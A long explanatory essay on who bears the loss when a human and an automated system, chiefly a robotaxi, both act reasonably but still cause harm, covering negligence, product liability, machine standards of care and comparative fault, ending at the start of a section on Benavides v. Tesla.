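# Who pays when a human and an AI system both acted reasonably and still caused harm

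## How two reasonable parties can cause an accident, and why the law struggles with it

Accident law settles who bears the cost when one person's activity injures another or damages their property. In England, the United States and other common-law countries, most of it belongs to tort, the law of civil wrongs. Its main rule is negligence, which requires people to compensate those they harm by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the care that the law expects of a careful person in the same circumstances. Product liability makes producers pay for harm from defective goods. Under either rule, a claimant has to show that something was wrong with a person's conduct or with a product.

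Two careful people can collide, and courts dealt with such accidents long before computers existed. AI adds a new kind of careful party. A machine that passes every test and a human who behaves sensibly can still cause harm together because each misjudges the other. The *residual loss* is the part of an accident's cost that remains when no party was at fault. Who should bear it when one party was a machine is still debated for road accidents, where the law and data are most extensive, and the question has begun to arise in medicine, finance and software.

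### The one-lane street

In a hypothetical accident, a driverless robotaxi and a human driver enter a city street from opposite ends. Parked cars leave only one usable lane, and no sign gives either direction priority. The robotaxi pauses. The driver thinks it is giving way and moves forward. Meanwhile, the robotaxi's software has predicted that the driver will wait, so the robotaxi moves forward too. The vehicles collide and hit a cyclist. The driver loses $60,000 and the cyclist $40,000. In this example, the cyclist did nothing wrong, neither vehicle's conduct fell below the required standard, and the robotaxi had no defect.

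This kind of misreading is ordinary. Drivers can seldom talk to each other, and Askari (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, describes how they instead reveal their intentions through small changes in speed or path. People respond to automated vehicles in much the same way. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) examined a human-driven car meeting an automated one at an intersection. The human driver accelerated early when the automated car was set to yield, but let it go first when it did not yield. The driver's use of the pedals followed a guess about what the automated car would do next.

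Pedestrians seem to make similar guesses from the absence of a signal. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) covers 23 cases in which a pedestrian hesitated in front of a left-turning vehicle, nine of them involving automated vehicles. In several, the pedestrian slowed even though the vehicle had not moved suddenly, possibly because it had not visibly slowed down. Nine cases is a small sample, and the explanation is the researchers' inference. Still, if pedestrians take steady speed as a refusal to yield, they will also take a pause as an offer to let them cross.

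Two automated vehicles can also misjudge each other, with no human involved. An experiment in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) sent two automated vehicles towards a road narrowing, each with a planner that assumed the other would keep its present speed. Both stopped short of the narrow stretch and stayed there. Each plan was sound given its forecast, but the two forecasts could not both come true. A standstill is harmless in itself, but if both sides move off in the same second, they collide as in the example.

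Narrow streets also leave little room for error. In *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles* (2024), ten volunteers each had to get past an oncoming vehicle between stationary cars. Four pulled aside and waited, four tried to squeeze into a gap and hit a stationary car, the wall or the other vehicle, and two got through. The test measured steering skill at least as much as the ability to read intentions, so it provides little evidence of how often misread pauses cause crashes.

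### Three accidents that look alike

A bystander who saw the collision could not tell which of three quite different things had happened.

It might have been an *unavoidable accident*, in which neither party could have done better without taking precautions that weren't worthwhile. Suppose that one in a million meetings on such streets ends in a $100,000 collision. The expected loss is ten cents per meeting, so a precaution isn't worth taking if the delay it causes costs road users more than that. Precautions can cause serious delay. Designers commonly program automated vehicles to yield to pedestrians unconditionally, as Soni and Fox (2026) note in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, and pedestrians can then learn to claim priority every time, until the vehicle makes no progress. Soni and Fox tested an alternative, based on the game of chicken, with a real vehicle and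 human subjects. The vehicle makes a credible threat of a very small risk of collision, or of a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close, so that other people sometimes give way. If vehicles take such risks often enough, somebody may eventually get hurt even though no single decision was a mistake.

The one-lane street is a case of *mismatched expectations*. The driver believed the robotaxi was waiting, the robotaxi's software predicted that the driver was waiting, and both acted sensibly on that basis. Neither could easily have done better alone, but together they might have prevented the crash at little cost with a lamp that had an agreed meaning or a local rule about which direction goes first. *eHMI for All* (2026) is a virtual-reality study of such signals, including light bands on the outside of automated vehicles. One of its scenes is an unsigned junction where German priority rules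 don't settle who goes first. Traffic from the right has priority and a vehicle turning left must let oncoming traffic pass, so every vehicle is left waiting for another and someone has to improvise.

Or the accident might have involved *unproved fault*. Perhaps the robotaxi's software mistook the oncoming car for a parked one because of a careless shortcut in testing, and nobody outside the company can show it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, lists the obstacles such a claimant would face there in *AI and the Law* (2025). Even a system's developers may be unable to explain a given output, expert evidence is expensive, and the relevant technical data may be trade secrets. Claimants must prove their case on the balance of probabilities, so a victim who can't prove a real fault receives nothing, just as if there had been no fault. Better access to the vehicle's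 logs would help that victim but not the cyclist on the one-lane street, because even a perfect log of that accident would show two sensible decisions.

### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant in negligence must show three things. The first is that the defendant owed them a *duty* of care, which is rarely in dispute between road users. The second is *breach*, meaning that the defendant took less than reasonable care. The third is *causation*, meaning that the harm would not have happened but for the breach and that harm of that sort was reasonably foreseeable.

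Arguments about AI often focus on foreseeability, because supposedly nobody can foresee what an opaque machine will do. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that passes rigorous testing but then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. Its makers could argue that the injury was unforeseeable, but they would have some difficulty, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable and the claimant need not show that anyone could have predicted the exact mechanism. A robot that moves around the same rooms as an infant might foreseeably hurt the child somehow. The makers may still win, because if they took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty, even if the injury was foreseeable.

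The claim in the one-lane street example fails at the same point, and a more generous approach to causation would not rescue it. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the legal statement on AI harms that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published in July 2026. Under that statement, courts may sometimes ask only whether a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage. But *AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that this principle applies where several parties have each contributed to one harm in breach of a duty of care. It therefore does not help a claimant when no defendant was careless.

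Real judges may not often accept the example's central assumption that both parties acted reasonably. In *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, Goudkamp argues that courts have raised the standard for motorists so far that it comes close to liability regardless of fault. The English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, though no learner can meet it. Judges sympathise with injured people and know that insurers will pay the damages. Goudkamp also cites the New South Wales Law Reform Commission, which observed in 1984 that relatively few defendants would be liable if courts strictly applied the standards of ordinary road users. A court that wanted the cyclist to recover could probably find that the human driver should have waited one more second. Courts have therefore spent decades compensating some victims of reasonable driving by calling the driver negligent,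 and applying the standard strictly would leave more victims to bear their own losses.

*Strict liability* removes the question of breach, because a person is liable for harm they caused without proof of carelessness. Product liability is the familiar example, though the claimant must still prove a *product defect*, which is a failing in the product's making, design or warnings. In Britain the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes this liability, and Whittaker notes that it currently covers AI only inside a physical product. That includes a robotaxi but probably not a pure software system. The product in the example has no defect, so its producer owes nothing either.

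### Who was driving

A court applying negligence law must also decide whose driving to judge. The usual scale comes from SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2 the human is driving, even with both feet off the pedals. At Level 2, called *driver assistance*, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, and the human must supervise constantly. *Levels of Automation*, from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, defines Level 3 as the level at which the system drives but the human must take over on request. At Level 4 the system drives within limited service areas and needs no human, and at Level 5 it would do so on all roads and in all conditions. The robotaxi in the example is at Level 4, as are the Waymo vehicles that carry paying passengers in several American cities. It has an *automated driving system*, which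 is hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions without a human supervising.

At the lower levels of driving automation, a human can be responsible for intervening even when nobody could have done so in time. Goudkamp imagines a car that hits a pedestrian because its automation fails, when a driver who was supervising properly had no time to intervene. The driver was not at fault, and the pedestrian has no claim under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 either, because the Act makes insurers pay without proof of fault only for vehicles that need no monitoring. The pedestrian can still bring a product claim against the manufacturer, but Goudkamp describes such claims as notoriously unsuccessful in the United Kingdom and expensive to bring.

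### Why the driver and the cyclist recover nothing

The common law leaves a loss with the victim unless there is a legal reason to move it to someone else. California's version of this rule is typical. As the California Legislature (2025) restates it in a bill analysis, people are responsible for injuries they cause wilfully or by "want of ordinary care", so nobody has to pay for an injury caused in neither way.

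The old justification for the rule is based on fairness and expense. Everyone has to act, and the public benefits from activity, so there is no obvious reason to charge people for harm they could not have guarded against. Shifting a loss through the courts also costs money without reducing the loss, and people who want protection can buy insurance. The cyclist can reasonably reply that the robotaxi company chose to put vehicles on that street and earns fares from them, while the cyclist had no part in the misunderstanding and gets no share of the fares. The question behind the alternatives to negligence is whether that justifies making the company pay.

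Under the default rule, every claim fails. The cyclist cannot show a breach by the human driver or by the robotaxi's *keeper*, the company that has the vehicle registered and runs it. The cyclist's claim against the producer also fails because there is no defect to prove. The driver's claims against the keeper and the producer fail for the same reasons. The driver is left with $60,000 of the $100,000 loss and the cyclist with $40,000.

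Insurance helps only those who have cover for their own losses. *Liability insurance*, also known as third-party insurance, pays what the policyholder legally owes to other people. Here the driver and the keeper owe nothing, so their liability insurers owe nothing, however generous the policies. *First-party insurance* covers the policyholder's own loss, whoever caused it. If the driver has enough of it, an insurer pays the $60,000 and spreads it across everyone who pays premiums. A cyclist without such cover bears the $40,000. An insurer that has paid a claim can normally recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, a right called *subrogation*, but nobody was legally responsible for this collision.

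### Why the AI cannot pay its share

No court can order an AI system to pay for its part in an accident, because AI systems have no legal personality, the status that allows a human being or a company to own property and be a party to a lawsuit. A robotaxi's software has no bank account either, so a judgment against it would collect nothing. If a jury or an insurer attributes a share of the loss to the AI, a person, a company, an insurer or the victim has to bear that share.

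The chauffeur comparison fails for the same reason. When a human taxi driver carelessly causes a crash, the employer pays under *vicarious liability*, which makes one person liable for another's wrong even if the first was not at fault. Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that vicarious liability cannot apply to an AI system, because no second legal person has committed a wrong. Claimants must instead show that the company itself was at fault, or rely on a special duty that it cannot delegate. Hospitals owe their patients such a duty, and according to Mishcon de Reya they are likely to be liable for AI harms it covers even if they were not negligent in allowing the AI's use.

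American legislators have worried more about companies that blame their software. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's percentage shares of fault. The provision does not change who pays for the accident on the one-lane street, because the keeper has no need to blame the AI when the claimant cannot show that anyone was careless.

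Other states have ruled out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and the sponsor of an Oklahoma bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". An Ohio bill would expressly prevent AI systems from owning property or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

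The opposite course, giving some AI systems legal personality, has had occasional support. The European Parliament raised it for robots in 2017, but nothing further came of it. The Law Commission says that personality might fill gaps in liability and encourage innovation, but that it might also shield developers from liability, and that an AI could be meaningfully accountable only if it held funds. The developer, the keeper or an insurer would presumably have to supply those funds. The AI would also need a standard of care, and if it met that standard, it would owe the cyclist no more than a careful human driver does.

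## What counts as reasonable conduct by a machine

A court must decide how a careful robotaxi would drive before it can find that one drove carelessly. A lenient test increases the residual loss, so more victims bear their own losses, while a demanding test makes the companies behind the machines pay for some crashes that the law would excuse in a human driver. Lawyers, legislators and engineers have proposed several tests, and a claimant would need different evidence for each.

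### The machine as a driver

One approach is to judge the software as a court would judge a human driver. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023), a law professor and a vehicle-safety engineer, propose that legislatures create a legal category called the *computer driver*. Anyone injured by its careless driving could then sue the vehicle's manufacturer in negligence. Under the model statute in their *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024), a computer driver is negligent if it fails to "imitate or exceed" the care that people would expect of an attentive, unimpaired human in similar circumstances.

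The claimant would rely on much the same evidence as in any other crash, such as camera footage, speeds, the road layout and perhaps a witness. Nobody would have to explain the software, so if a robotaxi ran a red light, the claimant could win without knowing whether a programming error or a dirty sensor caused it. The proposal would therefore help many victims of unproved fault, who often can't afford a product claim. It wouldn't help the cyclist on the one-lane street, because an attentive human might well have moved forward when the robotaxi did.

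Widen and Koopman want a statute partly because the US federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers, but driving software is both. Without the new category, they argue, responsibility for liability rules would shift towards the federal government as software replaces human drivers. They would also keep the ordinary defences, including the claimant's own carelessness.

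Cars that share the driving with a human need further rules. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, propose four modes of operation (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and rules for when responsibility passes from machine to human. Under their model statute, the human cannot be at fault as a matter of law during part of that handover. A manufacturer therefore presumably couldn't escape liability by having its car hand back control a second before impact.

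Missouri legislators tried to enact a similar standard in 2026. *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 2069 & 2208* would have treated an engaged automated driving system as the driver. In a negligence claim, a court would have compared its driving with that of "a careful and prudent driver under the same or similar circumstances". Missouri's traffic law already demands "the highest degree of care" from human motorists, so this standard would not have been lenient. Unlike Widen and Koopman's proposal, the bill would have made the vehicle's owner pay for the system's acts. It also expressly denied the system legal personhood.

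Treating the software as the driver can leave victims worse off if there is no owner to pay. Government Technology reports one lawyer's objection to an automated-vehicle bill that would have excused the human operator while the system was driving. The lawyer argued that victims would be left with a product claim, which is harder to pursue.

The Reason Foundation raised a different objection to the Missouri bills in *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), which it submitted to a state Senate committee in April. It called the liability clauses premature, arguing that the common law can probably adapt, that no evidence shows existing standards are inadequate, and that legislators should wait for litigation to expose a gap. Dozens of states have authorised automated vehicles without special liability rules, and the Missouri bills as first introduced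 would have done the same. But a lack of failed lawsuits is weak evidence that victims can recover damages, since people who can't afford an expert on driving software may never sue.

Trial attorneys and the Teamsters union also testified against the legislation, according to a committee summary from the Missouri House of Representatives. Opponents questioned how well the vehicles perform in ice and snow. Insurers and other witnesses who took no side warned that motor insurers would have to base their calculations on product liability instead of negligence. The clause on careful and prudent driving would have addressed at least part of that concern.

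The House passed the bill on 12 March with 96 votes in favour (FastDemocracy, *Establishes provisions relating to autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A month after the Senate voted "do pass" on 20 April, BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that vote as the last action. Missouri's regular session had ended by then, so the bill appears to have died in the Senate.

### The machine as a product

In a product claim, the court examines the software's design as well as how it drove. Many American courts require the claimant to show a *reasonable alternative design*, one that would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. Courts applying European Union law instead consider whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

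After a crash, a claimant can easily suggest what the machine should have done differently, but it is hard to prove that the change would be safer overall. If the robotaxi on the one-lane street had waited two more seconds after its pause, the collision wouldn't have happened. But the manufacturer would have to make that change in every vehicle, and longer waits might cause rear-end collisions or more standoffs elsewhere. The claimant would need evidence about thousands of other encounters, and the manufacturer has most of that data.

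The Utah Legislature's *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026), effective 6 May 2026, require a claimant who alleges a defect in a Level 4 or Level 5 system to prove that a reasonable and feasible alternative existed. The claimant must also prove that the system, "at scale and in the aggregate", causes more injuries than humans doing a similar task. A manufacturer or developer has a complete defence to a product claim if its system reduces injuries overall, and nobody may sue it for ordinary negligence over the system's driving. So if a robotaxi from a fleet with an excellent record drove through a red light and hit someone, the product claim would fail. The victim could still claim up to $100,000 from the registered owner or the company that dispatched the vehicle, without proving fault. The liability provisions expire in July 2030.

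Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, would use a machine's safety record to decide whether negligence or strict liability applies to its supplier. Abbott, a law professor, objects that courts judge people under negligence but apply strict liability to the suppliers of machines that cause the same injuries. That makes machines more expensive to use, even where replacing people with them would prevent accidents. If a supplier could show that an autonomous machine was safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would have the supplier pay only if the machine's act was negligent. By "autonomous" Abbott means that the machine controls how it completes a task. A passenger tells a self-driving car where to go, for instance, but does not decide when it brakes.

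But the strict liability that Abbott wants to replace depends on a product defect. Where victims must show an alternative design to prove a defect, a claim about the machine's driving could be easier to win. If so, Abbott's proposal, which was meant to encourage automation, would give victims a simpler claim, much as Widen and Koopman's would.

Abbott's condition is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Crash statistics usually compare machines with all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A machine could be much safer than that average and still drive worse than a reasonable person. Even a fair comparison shows only how the machine performs on average, and a careful driver with a clean record can still be negligent on a particular occasion.

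### A formula for keeping a safe distance

Fleet statistics are also hard to collect. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. At 30 mph, a company would need more than 30 million miles of driving to show that its vehicles matched this rate, and about 30 billion to show that they were a thousand times safer. It would have to repeat the driving after any change to the planning software.

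Three engineers from Mobileye, a driving-technology company, proposed a mathematical model of careful driving called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. They present it as one interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. It formalises five common-sense rules, including not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited. A vehicle that obeys the rules should never cause a crash, though someone else may still drive into it.

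The rule for following another car assumes a bad but plausible sequence of events. The car in front brakes hard. For a short response time, the car behind not only fails to brake but speeds up, and then it brakes more gently than the car in front. The minimum safe gap is the distance that still prevents a collision:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The response time is ρ, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

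Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. A driver who responds in one second needs a gap of 15 + 1 + 36.1 − 14.1, or about 38 metres. A driver who responds in 0.3 seconds needs 4.5 + 0.1 + 30.4 − 14.1, or about 21 metres. A gap of 30 metres is safe for the driver with the shorter response time but unsafe for the other. If the worst case happened at that distance, the driver who takes one second to respond would hit the stopped car in front at about 8 metres per second (18 mph).

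A court using this test would need only the vehicles' logs and agreed values for the parameters, but someone would still have to decide which values are reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set them, and that they may differ between robots and humans because a robot usually responds sooner and can brake more effectively. If the robot in the example could also count on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, its required gap would shrink to about 11 metres, a distance at which a human driver would be tailgating.

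The assumption about how hard the front car can brake matters as much. If the front car might stop instantly, the slower driver would need a gap of about 52 metres, and traffic could hardly flow if everyone kept such gaps. Assuming a maximum braking rate allows shorter gaps and keeps traffic moving, but those gaps won't prevent every collision. If the front driver brakes at 9 metres per second squared to avoid a child, that exceeds the assumed maximum of 8, and the car behind may hit the front car despite keeping the required gap. Few courts would call either driver careless, so the loss would be residual.

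The model can also imply fault where the usual standard does not. It requires two cars approaching each other head-on to brake while both still have room to stop. If the cars on the one-lane street were each moving at 3 metres per second, with a one-second response time and the same acceleration and braking values as before, they would need about 14 metres between them. If both had responded properly from that distance, they couldn't have collided. A court that adopted the formula would probably conclude that at least one braked too late, so the cyclist would have someone to sue.

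### Modelled human drivers

Most traffic situations are more complicated than one car following another, so regulators and companies also simulate a human in the situation the machine faced and compare the human's result with the machine's. United Nations Regulation 157 (2021) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without human driving. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation separates preventable from unpreventable collisions by simulating a "skilled and attentive human driver" in three types of scenario. Similarly, the safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

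These phrases leave much to the judgment of whoever builds the simulation. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* compared driver models in recorded traffic and in simplified versions of the same events, and found that simplifying the events affected how well the simulated drivers performed. The effect depended on the type of scenario, the driver model and the criteria for passing. Two competent experts could therefore agree about what happened in a crash but disagree about whether a careful human would have avoided it.

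Waymo tests its software against a model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Engineers collect dangerous situations from human crashes, near-crashes and Waymo's own testing, recreate them mostly in simulation, and compare the software with the model on collisions and serious injuries. The software must do at least as well as the model across groups of related scenarios, though not in every variation.

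This benchmark is demanding in some respects. No real person meets it, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes. The model also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and is scored on whichever works best, while a human has to pick one in advance. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the road user responding to someone else's mistake.

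But the test covers only that responding role. It begins with another road user's surprising action and leaves out sensor failures, which Waymo tests separately. Kusano and colleagues also don't weight the scenarios by how often they happen, so the results can't provide an overall crash rate. The method suits the one-lane street case poorly because each party's move surprised the other. If the simulation starts when the human driver moves forward, it may not test whether the robotaxi should have moved at all.

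### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

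Waymo presented the crash as evidence of its software's value. *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (Waymo, 2026) says that the vehicle detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph.

If the model's inputs are right, Waymo's comparison is good evidence against a claim that the software braked too late. A court would want to check when the girl first became visible and what response time Waymo gave the imaginary human driver, since a small change in either could alter the 14 mph figure. Because the comparison gives that driver the robotaxi's speed and position, it can't show that 17 mph was a sensible speed for passing a queue of cars outside a school.

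Koopman makes this objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, arguing that a careful driver would have adjusted to the risk before any child appeared. Children commonly step out between cars during the school run. Koopman also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which might show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

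The robotaxi was going 17 mph, well below the 25 mph limit, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Waymo's figures suggest that at 15 mph it might not have hit the girl. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. The robotaxi slowed from 17 to 6 mph before impact, which reduces the square by 253 (289 minus 36). The square of 15 is only 225, so a car that began at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching her. The estimate is rough, because real braking isn't perfectly steady, and it doesn't prove that 17 mph was careless. Plenty of human drivers would have gone faster. But it does show that a crash can be unavoidable once a child appears, even if driving more slowly a few seconds earlier would have prevented it.

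Federal investigators are examining the earlier decisions. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" in those conditions, and it plans to examine how Waymo intends its vehicles to behave around schools at drop-off time. The NTSB had not published a probable cause by September 2026. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of damages trials, so a civil court would have to decide for itself whether the robotaxi had approached too fast.

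### Human or machine ability

The computer driver and modelled human standards both judge a machine against human ability. One advantage is that judges and jurors know roughly what to expect of a careful person, as do other road users, who plan their movements accordingly. A human standard also avoids penalising companies for improving their software. If courts judged each machine by its own best performance, a company whose software responded in 0.3 seconds could be liable for a crash when a rival with slower software would be excused, and it would have less reason to build the faster system.

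The argument for holding a machine to a higher standard than a human is that the law requires reasonable care in the circumstances, which include the machine's abilities. American courts can take a person's exceptional skill into account when judging what that person should have done. It would be odd to excuse a robotaxi that detected a pedestrian in the dark and failed to brake, merely because a human driver would not have seen the pedestrian. The company also chose to replace the human driver, often while advertising that its machine was better.

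The following-distance example suggests that neither measure works alone. Applying the human standard to a robot would require it to keep a 38-metre gap, which is more than it needs, and would excuse a malfunction that slowed its response to a human's full second. A sensible standard would probably use human care as a minimum and also require the machine to use the abilities that competent systems of its kind have. Comparing it with other systems, instead of with its own best performance, would reduce the penalty for being the first to introduce a better one. Machines would also have to match people at tasks that people do well, such as recognising that a line of cars outside a school probably contains children.

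Abbott would eventually also judge humans by what machines can do. Once computers are safer than people and a practical substitute for them, a court would ask what a computer would have done in the human defendant's place. People could still drive, but they might be liable even when they did their best. On the one-lane street, this standard would help the cyclist only if a reasonable computer would have waited in the human driver's position. The robotaxi's own software moved forward, which gives little reason to think a reasonable computer would have waited.

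English law may already contain a limited version of this idea. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consulted Abbott and other experts on its July 2026 statement about AI harms. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce accepts in the statement that a professional's duty of care may sometimes include using AI where a competent peer would have used it. A professional who failed to use a better machine could then be negligent for that reason alone.

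The taskforce concludes more broadly that existing English law can generally deal with harm from AI. In negligence, it considers careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications more likely to be liable than developers of general-purpose models. Where an AI system acts autonomously, it thinks the developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Freshfields explains that much would depend on the system's capabilities and limitations, its autonomy and the supervision it should have had. A claimant would therefore still be arguing about what a careful company would have done, so this seems to stop short of liability without fault, even though some kind of accident is foreseeable with almost any moving machine.

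The statement is not legally binding, though Mills & Reeve, a law firm, expects it to influence judges. It would not change the outcome on the one-lane street, because without fault or a defective product "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

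## Comparative fault: dividing a loss by percentages, and what jurors do with the AI's share

The cyclist on the one-lane street had nobody to sue because everyone had been careful. If the driver and the robotaxi company had both been careless, a court would have had to divide the loss between them. Most American states do this with *comparative fault*, a rule that sets each party's share of the loss by its percentage of the fault. Jurors usually choose the percentages. They can't assign one to an AI system, although many people would like to.

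### From carelessness to a payment

Suppose the driver was reading a text message while driving into the street, and the robotaxi's keeper had installed a software update without testing it properly. As before, the driver loses $60,000 and the cyclist loses $40,000.

The jury first decides whether each party took less than reasonable care and whether that lapse helped cause the harm. Anyone who did nothing wrong, such as the cyclist, gets 0%. The jury then divides 100% of the fault among the others. It has no formula for this, and here it might settle on 50% each for the driver and the keeper. The judge applies those percentages to the damages.

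The driver was partly to blame for the driver's own loss, so the claim against the keeper shrinks. Under *pure comparative fault*, the driver recovers half of the $60,000. Many states add a cut-off. A *50% bar* leaves claimants with nothing if their share is half or more, while a *51% bar* does so only if it is more than half. Under *contributory negligence*, an older rule that a few states have kept, any fault at all defeats the claim. The driver would recover these amounts:

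| Driver's share of fault | Pure comparative fault | 50% bar | 51% bar | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $48,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $0 |
| 51% | $29,400 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 67% | $19,800 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) calls these sudden drops "liability cliffs". Under the 50% bar, the award falls from $30,600 to nothing if the driver's share of fault rises from 49% to 50%.

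The cyclist has no share of fault to deduct, so the court only has to decide who pays the $40,000. Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own $20,000 share. If the driver has no money or insurance, the cyclist loses that half. Under *joint and several liability*, the cyclist can collect all $40,000 from the keeper, who can then seek $20,000 from the driver but bears the loss if the driver can't pay.

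That risk can be large. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a $100,000 injury for which the victim and a rich defendant are each 1% at fault and a poorer defendant is 98% at fault. Under joint and several liability, the rich defendant may have to pay $99,000. Some states therefore apply the rule only to defendants whose share passes a threshold, such as 51%.

### When every share is zero

If the driver was watching the road and the keeper had tested the update, and the jury finds that both took reasonable care, neither is liable and the jury never reaches the percentages. The shares couldn't be calculated anyway, because each party's share is its own fault divided by the total fault, and when nobody is at fault that means dividing zero by zero.

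Percentages measure only relative fault. If the driver and the keeper made equally trivial mistakes, each gets 50% of the fault, just as they would if both had been outrageously reckless. The cyclist is entitled to the whole $40,000 in either case, and gets nothing if neither of them was careless at all.

A court that wants to help the cyclist therefore needs to find only a little fault. If the keeper's lapse was the only one, the keeper's share is 100%, however small the lapse. If Goudkamp is right, English judges have done something similar to motorists for decades. An automated vehicle gives them more decisions in which to find fault, because its developer made and recorded thousands of them about testing, speeds and routes before it reached the street. In the Santa Monica crash, for example, a lawyer could criticise the robotaxi's approach speed instead of its braking.

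If a court went looking for a lapse by the company because it wanted somebody to pay, the cyclist would be compensated, but the process would be expensive and erratic. Two victims with identical injuries might get different results because only one had a lawyer who could afford to search the company's records. The company would also learn little about preventing the next accident.

Dividing liability between the human user and the AI's manufacturer does not guarantee that injured people are compensated either. In *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, law professor Robertson (2024) rejects the carmakers' position that a driver who supervises a partly automated car is solely responsible for its crashes. Robertson expects courts to divide liability between driver and manufacturer in many cases, and wants them to treat the two as parts of one collaborative system. But Robertson also says that injured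 people will probably bear the cost in some situations, including when the harm occurs without a defect.

### Dividing the loss by cause

Even an accident without fault has causes, so a court that measured causal contribution would always have something to divide. But the usual legal test of causation gives only a yes or a no. The collision would not have happened if either the driver or the robotaxi had waited. Both were necessary, so it makes little sense to call one 30% of the cause and the other 70%. The obvious solution is to divide the loss equally among all the necessary causes.

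Unfortunately, the victim is usually one of the parties sharing the loss. The cyclist would have escaped injury by taking a different street. If the driver, the keeper and the cyclist split the $40,000 injury equally, each bears $13,333. The vehicles would presumably have collided without the cyclist there, so the driver and the keeper split the driver's $60,000 loss. In total, the driver and the keeper would each bear $43,333 and the cyclist $13,333. Both victims do better than under the default rule, but the cyclist still bears part of the loss just for having been there.

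The driver's share also depends on how many causes the court counts. If one company developed the robotaxi's software and another runs the vehicle, the driver's loss has three necessary causes instead of two, and the driver bears $20,000 of it instead of $30,000. Corporate structure shouldn't decide what a victim recovers. The court could avoid this by weighting the causes differently, such as by the danger each vehicle poses, but that is a form of strict liability.

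*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a more elaborate map of causes, a graph that traces how developers, deployers, users and AI systems affected one another. The graph also includes evidence about an AI system's goals, predictions and safety features, and a court would use the safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. When someone was at fault but this has not been proved, the graph might help the victim find out whose decision led to a crash. But it is meant to apportion culpability, and the one-lane street case involves none.

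### Benavides v. Tesla

Juries have seldom had to divide a loss between a human driver and the maker of a driving system. A Miami jury did so in August 2025. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes the decision as the first federal verdict about a fatal accident involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system.

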